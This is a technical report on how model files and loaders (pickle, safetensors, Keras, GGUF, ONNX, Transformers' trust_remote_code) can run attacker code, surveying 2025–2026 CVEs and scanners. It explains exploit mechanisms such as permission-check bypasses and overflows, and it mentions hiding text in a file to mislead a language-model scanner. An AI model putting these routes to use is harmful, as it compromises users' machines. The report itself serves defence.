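### SafePickle and DITTO

Two scanners published in 2026 are designed to improve on checking function names against a list. SafePickle, by Ohayon and colleagues, calculates what proportion of a file's opcodes belong to each type. A conventional machine learning classifier, trained on labelled examples, then uses these proportions to classify the file as malicious or benign. This takes about a millisecond and requires no knowledge of the library that made the file. Because the proportions don't include function names, SafePickle can't distinguish a harmful call from a harmless one with the same structure.

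DITTO, by Qin and colleagues, examines what a file does with each function. It lets the framework's own loader find the pickle data, which avoids the mismatches that Liu and colleagues exploited. It then simulates the pickle machine. When an instruction would import, call or alter something sensitive, DITTO records the step without carrying it out. It discards routine steps, and a language model judges whether the rest serve to rebuild a model. DITTO can accept, for example, a file that uses getattr to fetch a network's own calculation method. The analysis takes about 4.2 seconds per file, compared with around 0.2 for competing scanners.

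| Tool | Basis of the decision | Harmless / malicious test files | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist | 252 / 84 | 10.7% | 6.3% |
| ModelTracer | Behaviour while loading | 252 / 84 | 47.6% | 0% |
| Weights-only loader | Fixed allowlist | 252 / 84 | 0% | 37.7% |
| PickleBall | Allowlist for each library | 252 / 84 | 0% | 20.2% |
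| SafePickle, own files | Opcode proportions | Part of 648 / 79 | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| SafePickle, PickleBall's files | Opcode proportions | 255 / 82 | 7.0% | 39.2% |
| DITTO | Language model's reading of the steps | 959 / 92 | 0% | 0.7% |

Ohayon and colleagues summarise their results with the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false alarms + missed)

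SafePickle reports an F1 score of 90.0% for its own scanner and at most 62.8% for existing scanners, all tested on the paper's own files. The detection rates behind the 90.0% fit a test of 16 malicious and 130 harmless files in which the scanner caught 14 malicious files, missed 2 and raised 4 false alarms. Those counts give an F1 score of 28 / (28 + 4 + 2), or 82%, for malicious files. The 90.0% matches the average of that score and the equivalent score for harmless files, while the existing scanners' scores cover only malicious files. SafePickle still scores highest on malicious files alone, but by a smaller margin.

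Its result on PickleBall's files is less convincing. The paper reports 81.2% for SafePickle and 76.1% for PickleBall, but the same table lists picklescan at 86.8%. SafePickle's detection rates in that test, shown above, give an F1 score of only about 59%. The paper also reports that ModelScan flagged every harmless file in PickleBall's collection, whereas Kellas and colleagues counted 16 of 252. At least one of the teams probably misread the tool's output.

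DITTO's results look much stronger, but its test set is not independent of the others. Of its 92 malicious files, 83 come from PickleBall's collection. Qin and colleagues dropped the one other file in that collection after finding it harmless. Most of DITTO's harmless files come from the team's own study of where existing scanners fail, which makes the comparison unusually hard on those scanners. Picklescan flagged 28.7% of the harmless files in this set, but about 7% of those in PickleBall's.

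DITTO's results also depend considerably on which language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of the default model, DITTO missed 24 malicious files, mostly simple demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. In 7 of the 20 false alarms the researchers examined, the default model's verdict contradicted its own reasoning. An attacker could also hide text in a file to mislead the language model. DITTO caught the only such file the team describes, but one file is too little evidence to rely on.

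### What safetensors stores

A safetensors file has three parts. The first 8 bytes give the length of the header. The header is a piece of JSON text that lists each array's name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file is the numbers themselves. For a two-by-two array, the header could be:

```json
{"weight":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}
```

"F32" means each number takes 4 bytes, so four numbers need 16 bytes, which matches the stated positions. The loader checks for this match before it uses the data. With a 62-byte header, the file is 86 bytes, not counting any padding. The header can also hold plain-text notes, but it has no field for a function to call.

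A bug in the software that reads safetensors files could still be dangerous. Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI paid Trail of Bits to look for such bugs. The 2023 audit found no flaw that would let a file run code, but it found that missing checks allowed a file to be valid in both safetensors and another format. The developers added the checks. Kellas and colleagues cite independent audits as the reason people consider the format secure.

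Measures of safetensors adoption seem to conflict. Qin and colleagues found that few popular new repositories contain pickle models, yet Ohayon and colleagues report that over two recent quarters people uploaded more than 1.3 million pickle files to Hugging Face and about 900,000 safetensors files. One likely reason is that the upload figures count every file in every repository, however obscure. Another is that many pickle files are not models. Transformers automatically saves training settings in a pickle file called training_args.bin, and Kellas and colleagues found such files beside adapted versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1, models originally released as safetensors. Opening the settings file runs the pickle virtual machine even if the weights are safe.

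The safetensors format also provides no way to check whether the weights are the ones the publisher intended or whether they contain a backdoor. If the model's architecture comes from code and configuration files in the same repository, an attacker can use those files to run code without changing the weights.

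## Code and configuration shipped with a model

A safetensors file holds a model's weights but not the code that runs the model. For most models, the Transformers library already includes that code, and the configuration file only selects which parts to use and sets sizes. A model with a new design needs code the library lacks, so its publisher uploads Python files with the weights. Anyone who uses that model has to run the publisher's code, even if the weights file is safe.

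### Why publishers ship Python code

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a new positional encoding, a way of representing where each word stands in a text. If the inventors published only the model's weights, every user would have to write the missing code. Including a Python file makes the model usable on the day of release. DeepSeek-R1, a well-known reasoning model from January 2025, came with such files.

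Version 4.56.0 of Transformers moved two methods of choosing a language model's next word out of the library and into separate repositories on the hub, according to the release notes copied in NewReleases' *pypi transformers 4.56.0*. People who want to use these methods now have to run code from those repositories.

Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74% of the total. The share was 3.20% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope, two smaller hubs. The team counted any repository with a certain tag or file names, so some of these models may load without the custom code. The percentages also are not weighted by popularity, and a new model design tends to need custom code when interest in it is highest.

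About half of the 128,487 Python files in the study could run while a model loads. The team searched these for malware with YARA, a tool that matches known patterns, and got matches in 7% of the Hugging Face repositories. But 83% of those matches were for the signature of a 3D file format, so they are poor evidence of malware. Several of Hugging Face's scanners found nothing in the code that runs during loading, but that isn't very reassuring because they mainly inspect saved model files, not Python source code.

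### What trust_remote_code promises

Suppose the gardening group invents its own network design. It puts the code in two Python files and adds an entry to config.json:

```json
"auto_map": {
  "AutoConfig": "configuration_garden.GardenConfig",
  "AutoModelForCausalLM": "modeling_garden.GardenModel"
}
```

Hugging Face's *Customizing models* explains how publishers create this entry. The entry links each general loading function in Transformers to a class in one of the bundled files. When a user loads the model, Transformers reads the entry, fetches the file and imports it. Importing a Python file executes it, so code in the file can run before the library starts building the network. An entry can also name another repository, in which case a user who inspects the model's folder won't find the code there.

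The trust_remote_code option controls whether this import can happen. It is off by default, so a loader that finds custom code stops with an error or prompts the user for permission. Turning it on lets the code run with all the user's privileges, and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* advises doing so only for repositories that users trust and whose code they have read. Siddiq and colleagues found that none of the five hubs they studied fully isolates custom code from the rest of the user's machine.

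They also read more than 600 online discussions about this option and its equivalent in PyTorch Hub. Some developers thought it only let the library read a model's metadata. Others confused it with choosing a fixed version of the repository, a separate precaution that Hugging Face's *Loading models* recommends for custom code. People who misunderstand the option may turn it on too readily. But in 2026, researchers found several ways for code to run even when users had left it off.

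### How a setting became running code

CVE-2026-4372 arose from a feature meant to make models faster. A kernel, in this context, is a small program that performs one calculation efficiently on a particular chip. Since version 4.50.0, Transformers has been able to fetch kernels from the hub, including kernels for attention, the step in which a language model relates each piece of text to the others. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* traces how a configuration file could reach this feature:

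1. Transformers downloaded config.json and created an internal object to hold the settings. It set the fields it knew, then copied every remaining field onto the object without checking the names.
2. One possible name was `_attn_implementation_internal`, which the library used to record its own choice of attention method. The leading underscore is a Python convention for "private", but Python doesn't enforce it.
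3. While building the model, Transformers read this field. If the value had the form "owner/name", the library treated it as a kernel repository on the hub.
4. An optional package, also named kernels, downloaded that repository and imported it. This ran whatever Python code the repository contained.

Transformers never checked trust_remote_code on this code path. If the kernel repository also supplied the functions the library required, the model loaded normally and the user saw nothing unusual.

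The developers had partly foreseen the danger. Transformers removed the private field when it saved a configuration and overwrote the public version when it read one. But it did not remove the private field when reading, even though the file may come from a stranger.

Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 5.3.0 with two changes. The copying step now skips this field and one similar field, and the kernel loader requires trust_remote_code for any repository outside an official collection, kernels-community. Pluto Security criticises the first change for using a denylist. An allowlist would be safer but hard to introduce, since Hugging Face requires custom configuration classes to accept any extra field. The second change matters more because it protects the import even if another field can reach it. Kernels from the official collection still run without trust_remote_code, so users depend on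 the security of the accounts that control it.

### Which versions were affected, and how many users

GCVE (2026), a public database that republishes CVE records, lists all versions before 5.3.0 as affected, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2289* uses the same wording. Pluto Security gives a narrower range, from 4.56.0 to 5.2.x. The wider range cannot be right, because Transformers could not load kernels from the hub before 4.50.0. The error seems to come from the record listing the first affected version as "unspecified".

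Pluto Security's range is better supported because it is based on a specific code change that Hugging Face released on 29 August 2025. Its lower limit is less certain than its upper one, because a copy of the *release notes* for 4.55.0 shows that users could already select a kernel from the hub as their attention method. The range excludes versions 4.50 to 4.55 based on Pluto Security's reading of how they handled the private field, so upgrading those too is the cautious choice.

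PyPI, the public index from which most people install Python packages, recorded about 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions in the 187 days before the fix. The attack also required the kernels package, which had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period, or 0.7% as many. Pluto Security argues that this requirement concentrated the risk rather than reducing it, because machines with graphics processors are the most likely to have the package and often hold valuable credentials. Those machines may well be more valuable targets, but the requirement very probably also greatly reduced the number of exposed machines.

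Both figures count downloads, not machines. An automated testing system may download the same package hundreds of times, while a company may download it once and copy it to a thousand servers. The figures also don't show how often a vulnerable copy of Transformers and the kernels package were on the same machine. An attack also required someone to load a malicious configuration on a vulnerable machine, which download counts can't measure. CISA recorded no known exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 26 May 2026.

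Many users were slow to upgrade, and they had little warning that the upgrade was urgent. Pluto Security reported the flaw on 23 February 2026, and Hugging Face released the fix nine days later. The release notes listed a security vulnerability among kernel fixes, without a severity rating or a CVE number. The CVE record appeared 81 days after the fix, and in the meantime an attacker could have worked out the flaw from the public code change. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions made up around 23% of weekly downloads.

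### Diffusers checked one thing and loaded another

Diffusers, another Hugging Face library, runs models that generate images, video and audio. A pipeline is the code that connects the parts of such a model. Publishers can supply their own pipeline code, and trust_remote_code is supposed to control whether it runs. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) explains why trust_remote_code often failed to do this.

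Loading had two stages. A download function fetched the repository, looked for custom code and applied the trust_remote_code check. The main loading function then read the downloaded folder again, determined separately which pipeline code to use and imported it without a second check. If the two stages differed in what they identified as custom code, code could run without permission.

In CVE-2026-44827, the download and loading functions handled an empty setting differently. If the user requested no custom pipeline, the setting's value was Python's None. The download function correctly treated this as no custom pipeline, but the loading function inserted the value into a file name, producing "None.py", and ran that file if the repository contained it.

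| Flaw | What the check examined | What the loader ran |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | A request with no custom pipeline | A file named None.py |
| CVE-2026-45804 | The configuration at the first request to the hub | Code named in a configuration that changed before the second request |
| CVE-2026-44513, pipeline from a second repository | The first repository's list of files | Pipeline code from the second repository |
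| CVE-2026-44513, model in a local folder, pipeline from the hub | Nothing, because no model download took place | Pipeline code from the hub |
| CVE-2026-44513, model in a local folder with custom parts | Nothing, because no model download took place | Python files in the folder |

In the last case, loading a local copy of the model ran its bundled code even with the option off, which may surprise people who download a model first so they can inspect it.

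CVE-2026-45804 is a race condition that requires the attacker to change the repository between the two requests, which Zaban and Shani measured as about 0.3 seconds apart. A repository with 100,000 fresh downloads a day receives about 1.16 per second, so one well-disguised change would affect 0.35 downloads on average (1.16 × 0.3). At 1,000 downloads a day, the attacker would need nearly 300 changes to expect one victim. The attack also fails against anyone who already has the files. It is much less practical than the other attacks, which work whenever a victim loads the model in the affected way.

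Diffusers 0.38.0, released on 30 April 2026, moved the check to the function that imports the code, which closed all five routes. Products that include their own copy of Diffusers need separate updates. In late August, GCVE (2026) still listed several of Red Hat's AI products as affected by CVE-2026-44513.

That flaw has a severity score of 8.8, compared with 7.8 for the one in Transformers. The scores differ only because the scorers classed the first attack as "network" and the second as "local", so the difference is a weak reason to update one library before the other.

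Zaban and Shani reported a related problem in Transformers that affects people who have turned trust_remote_code on. Some loading routes record the repository's version when they read the configuration but don't pass it to the function that fetches the code. That function fetches the newest version, so users may run code that differs from what they reviewed. Transformers prints a warning about the new file but runs it anyway. The findings appeared in July 2026, days after an intrusion at Hugging Face. According to *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026), the intrusion exploited the company's dataset processing, not model loading.

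### LightGlue and the permission in the file

LightGlue is a model that matches points between two photographs. Transformers may also have to load a second model that finds the points, and that step has its own trust_remote_code setting. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-45946* (2026) describes CVE-2026-5241, in which the library read this second setting from the downloaded config.json. A publisher could set it to "true" there, and the bundled code would run even if the user had explicitly chosen "false".

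Positive Technologies says Transformers 5.2.0 is affected. The two changes that fixed the kernel flaw would not stop this attack, because one skips other configuration fields and the other protects only kernel loading.

### Code that reaches the disk but does not run

Publishers can now supply methods of choosing a model's next word as Python files. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, reports in *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026) that versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 of the library copied such a file to the user's machine before asking for permission to run it. If the user refused, the code did not run, but the file stayed.

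Hugging Face could reasonably argue that the safeguard worked, because the option controls whether code may run, and an ordinary download of a repository also leaves Python files on the disk. But according to CERT/CC, the other loading functions in Transformers require the user's approval before fetching or saving any code, so this one broke the library's usual rule. CERT/CC adds that when several loads share the folder, a later load that the user did approve might pick up the old file, though it doesn't demonstrate this.

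The CVE definition includes breaches of an implicit security policy, which is enough to justify the number CERT/CC cites, CVE-2026-80047. But the flaw needs a second step to allow remote code execution, and it is much less serious than the others. Asking before saving the file would fix it.

CERT/CC notified Hugging Face on 4 August 2026. When it published the note on 1 September, it knew of no patch and had received no statement from the company. The note lists affected versions only up to 5.8.1, which may be the last version somebody tested. Transformers had reached 5.22.0 by 29 October, according to Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes*, and newer versions aren't necessarily safe just because the note doesn't list them.

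### Metadata that names a function

The three flaws that Unit 42 found in libraries from NVIDIA, Salesforce and Apple needed no bundled Python files at all. All three libraries used Hydra, a tool maintained by Meta that builds Python objects from written settings. The settings give the name of the thing to create and the values to create it with. The library developers used this to create parts of their own models, but Hydra accepts the name of any function that Python can import:

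```yaml
_target_: builtins.print
_args_: ["hello"]
```

When a vulnerable library passes these settings to Hydra, Python prints "hello". This has the same effect as the earlier pickle example, but uses a plain text file.

NVIDIA's NeMo, a toolkit used mainly for speech and language models, read the settings from a file packed with the weights. Unit 42 thinks the flaw had existed since at least 2020, and in January 2026 it counted over 700 models in NeMo format on Hugging Face. Salesforce's Uni2TS, a library for forecasting trends, read settings from config.json. FlexTok, an image library from Apple and a Swiss university, could also read them from the plain-text notes in a safetensors header. Uni2TS and FlexTok accept weights only in safetensors format, which worked as intended. The danger came from what the libraries did with the text that accompanied the weights.

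Unit 42 told the companies in April 2025, and all three libraries now use allowlists. NeMo's fix, in version 2.3.2, first checks whether the name begins with that of an approved package. A name that starts with "nemo" can still lead to one of Python's operating-system functions, because a module inside NeMo may have imported them. NeMo therefore also looks up what the name refers to and checks that the result belongs to an approved class or module. Hydra's developers instead wrote a denylist that compares names, which has the same weakness as NeMo's first check, and their documentation warns against relying on it.

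Unit 42 had found no attacks using these flaws by December 2025. It found that models on Hugging Face used more than a hundred different Python libraries, almost 50 of which used Hydra in some way. Many of those libraries may use it safely, since the danger arises only when the settings come from an untrusted file.

Text from a model file can also be executed as code without a tool like Hydra. Transformers includes scripts that convert models from older formats into its own. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) reports that the script for SEW, a speech recognition model, executes text from the model file as Python. A second advisory from the organisation, which belongs to the security company Trend Micro, reports an identical flaw in the script for HuBERT, another speech model. The Zero Day Initiative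 submitted both reports through a bug-bounty programme in October 2025. The vendor rejected them a month later, and the Zero Day Initiative published the advisories in December, while the flaws were still unpatched.

The advisories give no reason for the rejection. One possible reason is that older speech models usually come as pickle files, which can already run code when loaded. Another is that few people run these scripts. But someone may convert an old model to a safer format because they distrust the original, and the flaw puts them at risk when they do. Snyk's *transformers@5.2.0 vulnerabilities* lists a code-injection flaw in a conversion function for a version released in 2026, so the problem probably persisted.

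### Where a permission check has to be

The security company ZeroPath says four of the trust_remote_code flaws all arise because the library enforces the rule at a level where untrusted configuration data can override it. That explanation fits the LightGlue flaw well and the kernel flaw fairly well, but it does not fit the Diffusers flaws. The None.py attack requires no change to the configuration, and in another case the user names the second repository.

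Each library handled permission to run code separately from running it. Diffusers checked for permission during download, so any route that skipped or confused the download also bypassed the check. Transformers required permission for bundled model code but not for kernels, which could also run arbitrary code. In LightGlue, the library checked at the right point but accepted permission from the publisher instead of the user. The metadata flaws arose because developers did not expect a setting to run code and so included no permission check.

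The strongest fixes put the check in the function that performs the import, so that every import goes through it. The function must also use the user's own answer and check the same version of the code that it is about to run. Even then, a developer who adds a new way to import code has to remember to use that function. Transformers already had a working `trust_remote_code` check for custom models when its developers added kernel loading, but the new feature bypassed it.

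## Other model formats and the programs that read them

Attackers can also cause harm through many model formats that are less permissive than pickle. Some of these formats can describe harmful operations, and a program that reads the file correctly will carry them out. Others hold only data, but attackers can exploit bugs in the programs that read them. Kellas and colleagues argue that a format's security depends on how much its operations can express.

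A model's file type is a poor guide to whether loading it can run code. XGBoost, a library for models built from decision trees, saves them as JSON text. Digregorio and colleagues explain that these models have a fixed structure, so the library supplies all the code and the file contains none. Keras also describes its models in JSON, but its files contain the names of Python classes and functions, which the loader looks up.

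### Keras layers that contain Python functions

Each layer of a neural network performs one calculation and passes on the result. Most Keras models use standard layers, but a Lambda layer contains a Python function that the programmer wrote, such as one that doubles every number. Keras saves the compiled function in the model file, so an attacker can put any Python code there. The security company JFrog traces the problem to CVE-2024-3660. Keras's main defence is safe_mode, an option, on by default, that blocks Lambda layers.

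CVE-2025-1550, from March 2025, let attackers run code from a Keras model file without using a Lambda layer. According to *CVE-2025-1550 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database, a model's configuration could specify any Python function and its arguments. For example, a file could list Python's print function as a layer, and Keras would call it while building the network. Keras 3.9 restricted imports to a list of trusted modules, mostly its own.

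Those trusted modules contained a function that turns safe mode off. GitLab's *CVE-2025-9906* (2025) describes how a file could call this function early in loading and then load a Lambda layer without restriction. Version 3.11.0 fixed this by accepting only object types that Keras is meant to save and by blocking several internal functions by name. Version 3.11.3 extended safe mode to the older HDF5 files for which Keras had silently ignored it.

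OSV's *CVE-2026-12481* (2026) reports a simpler flaw from July 2026, in which one function in Keras 3.14.0 treated safe mode as off when it was unset. The flaw affects programs that rebuild a layer directly from its settings, outside the normal loading process.

Google's security team told Digregorio and colleagues that "a truly safe_mode in Python for this isn't really possible". At least six CVEs between March 2025 and July 2026 involve bypasses of safe mode, which supports that view. Each fix has made attacks harder, though, so there is little reason to turn safe mode off. Many users don't have the fixes. After version 3.9.0 came out, people still downloaded versions from 2023 more often than most newer releases.

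Skops, a JSON-based format that Hugging Face introduced for scikit-learn models, relies on the user's judgement instead. It lists any unfamiliar types in a file and loads the file only if the user approves them. Digregorio and colleagues discovered a way around this check (CVE-2025-54412). Skops showed the user the names of a module and an item inside it, both taken from the file, but then ignored the module name and took the function from Python's operator module. The user could therefore approve a harmless name and get a different function. Version 0.12.0 requires the module name in the file to match the module Skops uses.

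The researchers also uploaded their test files to Hugging Face, with its permission, several weeks after the CVEs became public. The hub labelled two malicious Skops files "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format. It labelled Keras models with harmless Lambda layers "Unsafe".

### SavedModel and TorchScript

TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, has its own format, SavedModel, which stores the weights together with a graph of the operations to perform and how results pass between them. Most of the operations are arithmetic, but JFrog points out that they also include ReadFile and WriteFile. A model could, for example, write "hello" to a text file every time it makes a prediction.

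Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *My model is malware to you*, identified 1,083 TensorFlow functions that remain available inside a saved model and sorted them by what they can do, including accessing files and sending messages over a network. They used 20 of the functions to build four attacks, which leaked a file, revealed the user's internet address, ran arbitrary code and gave the attacker a command line. Hugging Face, TensorFlow Hub and ModelScan detected none of the four.

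These attacks begin when someone uses the model, not when they load it, so a tool that monitors only loading would miss them. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes RE-MOAT, a tool that also monitors the model in use. It caught all four attacks, but four published examples are little evidence of how it would handle new ones.

TensorFlow's security policy, like PyTorch's, treats models as programs and does not count this as a vulnerability, so no version of TensorFlow fixes it. The policy tells users to run untrusted models only in a sandbox, an isolated environment. It adds that even a file of trained values can be dangerous if the user's own code uses something from it, such as a piece of text, as a file path.

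The same operations did receive a CVE when they appeared inside a Keras model. Keras's TFSMLayer layer loads a SavedModel from a given location. Red Hat's *Bug 2457856 (CVE-2026-1462)* (2026) reports that Keras 3.13.0 loaded an attacker's SavedModel even with safe mode on, which allowed code to run once the victim used the model. TensorFlow had told users to expect this behaviour, but Keras's safe mode was supposed to prevent it.

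TorchScript, PyTorch's equivalent, uses a restricted form of Python. Kellas and colleagues include it among the formats that can introduce executable content during loading. Its best-known flaw is probably CVE-2025-32434, a vulnerability in PyTorch's weights-only loader that was fixed in version 2.6.0. The fix restored the loader's restrictions, but a user who chooses to run a TorchScript file is still running a program.

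### The layout of a GGUF file

GGUF is much closer to safetensors. Its main reader is llama.cpp, a free program written in C and C++ that runs language models on ordinary computers. The format's specification comes from ggml, the numerical library underneath llama.cpp. A toy file with one setting and one two-by-two array of weights would look like this:

| Part | Contents in the toy file | Bytes |
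|---|---|---|
| Header | The letters "GGUF", the format version, and the number of arrays and settings | 24 |
| Metadata | One setting, general.architecture, with the value "llama" | 45 |
| Tensor table | The array's name ("weight"), dimensions, number type and position | 46 |
| Padding | Zeros, so that the weights start at a multiple of 32 | 13 |
| Weights | Four numbers of 4 bytes each | 16 |

A tensor is an array of numbers. A real model's metadata also includes the vocabulary and the chat template. Each piece of text begins with its length, which the program uses to determine how many bytes to read.

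The weights in the toy file end at byte 144. To load them, the reader goes to the position given in the tensor table and takes 16 bytes. It ignores anything after byte 144, so anyone could add other data there and the model would work as before. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, found real models with a Windows program after the weights. Loading such a model does not start the program, so the attacker needs some other way to run it.

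Safetensors readers reject files with extra bytes. According to the safetensors source code, the reader adds the 8 bytes that store the header's length, the length of the header and the offset at which the last array ends, then compares the total with the size of the file. For the earlier 86-byte example, the sum is 8 + 62 + 16 = 86. One extra byte would make the file 87 bytes long, and the reader would stop with an error. Each array must also start where the previous one ends. According to the safetensors documentation, this rule prevents the double-format files that the 2023 audit found were possible. A GGUF reader could make a similar check, allowing for padding, because the tensor table contains the necessary information.

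### Memory errors in GGUF readers

Suppose a program written in C reads a model file and reserves 8 bytes of memory, called a buffer, for the model's name. The file lists the name as "garden_chat1" and its length as 12 bytes. If the program doesn't check whether the name fits, it copies all 12 bytes. The first eight fill the buffer, and the last four, "hat1", overwrite whatever comes next in memory. Often the program just crashes. But if the overwritten memory determines which instructions the program runs next, an attacker who chooses the new bytes carefully may be able to take control.

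Most programs that read model files check lengths, so real attacks often target the arithmetic behind the check. Computers store whole numbers in a fixed amount of space, and a result that is too large wraps round to a small one, an error called integer overflow. A one-byte number can't exceed 255, so 200 + 100 gives 44 instead of 300. A program that reserves 44 bytes and then copies 300 writes 256 bytes past the end of the reserved memory.

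OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025), published in July 2025, records an overflow of this kind in llama.cpp's GGUF reader. The developers' fix missed some of the affected code, so the same function could still reserve too little memory and then write at least 528 bytes of the attacker's data past the end of it, as Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) describes. Build b8146 of llama.cpp contains a fix for this remaining flaw.

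A separate flaw affected the function that calculates the size of an array. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) gives an example in which the function returned 4 MB for an array that should take up exabytes. The function uses 64-bit numbers, which wrap around to zero at 2⁶⁴, so a true size of 2⁶⁴ bytes plus 4 MB would produce that answer. The developers fixed this in build b7824. The record describes remote code execution as a potential result. That caution is reasonable, because using memory corruption to run code usually takes much more work.

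Safetensors avoids this mistake by using multiplication that returns an error on overflow instead of wrapping around. GGUF could be read just as safely, so these flaws are in llama.cpp rather than in the format.

Two readers of the same format can also differ in what they check. Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026) lists six problems that an AI agent from Nous Research found in the C++ reader and a Python reader. The C++ reader rejects an array with more than four dimensions. According to the advisory, the Python reader has no limit, so a file could declare more than four billion dimensions and make it try to load about 32 GiB of data.

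The advisory's most severe claim, a missing limit on the padding setting, needs more support. The agent published it on the day of the audit, without confirmation from the developers. The advisory's sample file also states the wrong length for one of its settings, so a program reading the file would probably reject it before reaching the supposed flaw. Other researchers have continued to find memory errors in llama.cpp. Underhill (2026) reports in *DEF CON 34* that a talk at that security conference in August revealed ten vulnerabilities in the program.

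### ONNX and files outside the model's folder

ONNX is a format for moving models between different libraries. It represents a model as a graph, as SavedModel does, but permits only a limited set of mathematical operators. Digregorio and colleagues note that scikit-learn's documentation calls it the most secure way to save a model. However, many kinds of scikit-learn model can't be converted to ONNX, and converted models are suitable for making predictions but not for much further training. Users can also install libraries that add operators, which may do more than arithmetic.

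An ONNX model can keep its weights in separate files, called external data, and the documented flaws involve these files. The main file records where each one is, and the program loading the model is supposed to accept only files inside the model's folder. An attacker can try to get around this restriction with a symbolic link, a small file that points to another file elsewhere.

Suppose the folder contains a link named weights.bin that points to the user's diary. Vulnerable versions of the reader check whether weights.bin is an ordinary file, but Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-27489* explains that the function they use follows links. It examines the diary, which is an ordinary file, so the check passes and the reader loads the diary as weights. OSV's *CVE-2026-27489* (2026) dates the record to 1 April 2026 and gives version 1.21.0 as the fix. GitLab's *CVE-2026-34447* (2026) describes a closely related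 flaw in the same source file.

The flaw is most dangerous on a service that accepts models from strangers and returns a converted copy, which could contain the stolen data. Reading a file doesn't by itself send it to the attacker, so someone who loads the model on a laptop is at less risk unless they later share the result.

A check for symbolic links would still miss hard links, which give an existing file a second name and, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-34446* (2026), look exactly like regular files. That vulnerability's severity score is only 4.7, partly because the attack is complex. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-49114* (2026), an attacker who could already write to the folder where a victim was saving a model could place a link there and make ONNX add data to another of the victim's files. ONNX 1.21.0 had already fixed both problems when the second record appeared in August 2026.

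### Chat templates that reach the operating system

Developers originally used Jinja, the language of chat templates, to build web pages. A template can contain loops, conditions and expressions. For example, the expression `{{ "hello" | upper }}` produces "HELLO".

By default, Jinja also lets a template inspect the Python objects it works with. Each object links to its class, and each class links to others, so a template can follow these links to functions that run operating system commands. This attack is called template injection. Running a template in this mode is safe only if it comes from someone the user trusts.

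Until May 2024, the llama-cpp-python package, which lets Python programs use llama.cpp, had a flaw (CVE-2024-34359) that let a malicious GGUF file run commands on the user's computer. The package took the chat template from the file and ran it in Jinja's ordinary mode, which allowed the template to run those commands. Users of llama.cpp itself were not exposed, because the Python package had added the unsafe step.

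Version 0.2.72 switched to Jinja's sandboxed mode, which blocks access to attributes whose names begin with an underscore, including those that lead from an object to its class and from there to other objects. The sandbox also stops a template from changing the program's lists and dictionaries. A template needs none of these abilities to arrange a conversation as text, so the restrictions have very little effect on ordinary models.

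Programs written in C++ can protect against malicious templates better than a sandbox inside Python, which has to recognise every route to a dangerous object. Düzgün explains that these programs run templates in a restricted engine without Python, so the usual attacks have no Python objects to exploit. The choice of engine also matters for safetensors models, which usually keep the same kind of template in a separate file. Neither the sandbox nor the restricted engine stops a template from adding text that changes the model's answers.

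### What each format can do

| Format | What a file can do by design | What a flaw in the reader has allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Call any function that Python can import | Not needed for an attack |
| Keras, safe mode off | Run Python functions stored in Lambda layers | Not needed for an attack |
| Keras, safe mode on | Build standard layers and custom ones the user has approved | Running code despite safe mode |
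| SavedModel | Read and write files when someone uses the model | Not needed for an attack |
| TorchScript | Run a program in a restricted form of Python | Probably, running code despite the weights-only setting |
| ONNX | Build a graph from a limited set of operators and load weights from the model's folder | Reading files outside that folder |
| GGUF | Load weights and settings, and supply a chat template | Memory corruption; in llama-cpp-python, commands run by a template |
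| Safetensors | Load weights and plain-text notes | No code execution found in the 2023 audit |

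## Flaws in machine learning libraries, servers and packages

The programs that read model files use other packages, which have their own dependencies. An inherited vulnerability is a flaw in one of these components, which the user didn't choose and may not know are installed. For example, someone who installs a program to serve a language model may also get a video decoder, because the developers wanted the program to accept video.

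### Fifteen flaws beneath three frameworks

In *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (2017), Xiao, Li and colleagues looked for such flaws in three frameworks popular at the time. Using the frameworks' sample applications, they found that TensorFlow depended on 97 Python modules, Torch (PyTorch's predecessor) on 48 Lua modules, and Caffe, a framework used mainly for images, on 137 libraries. They counted Caffe's libraries with a different tool, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

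The team found dozens of flaws, largely by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many altered inputs until it fails. Fifteen of the flaws received CVE numbers. All of these were in packages the frameworks depend on, including eleven in OpenCV, a library for reading and processing images.

Another flaw was in NumPy, a library for arithmetic on arrays. Its function for padding arrays never finished when given an empty array, so a specially made sound file could hang a sample program that classifies city noises.

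A flaw in OpenCV was much more serious. A BMP picture can include a palette, which lists its colours. OpenCV reserved 1,024 bytes for the palette but took the palette's length from the picture, so a false length made it write past the reserved memory. With a crafted picture, the researchers opened a remote shell on a computer running Caffe's sample image classifier. Because the attack came through the classifier's input, it would have worked even if the model was harmless and stored in a safe format. The paper adds that memory errors could also change a classifier's answers, though it doesn't demonstrate this.

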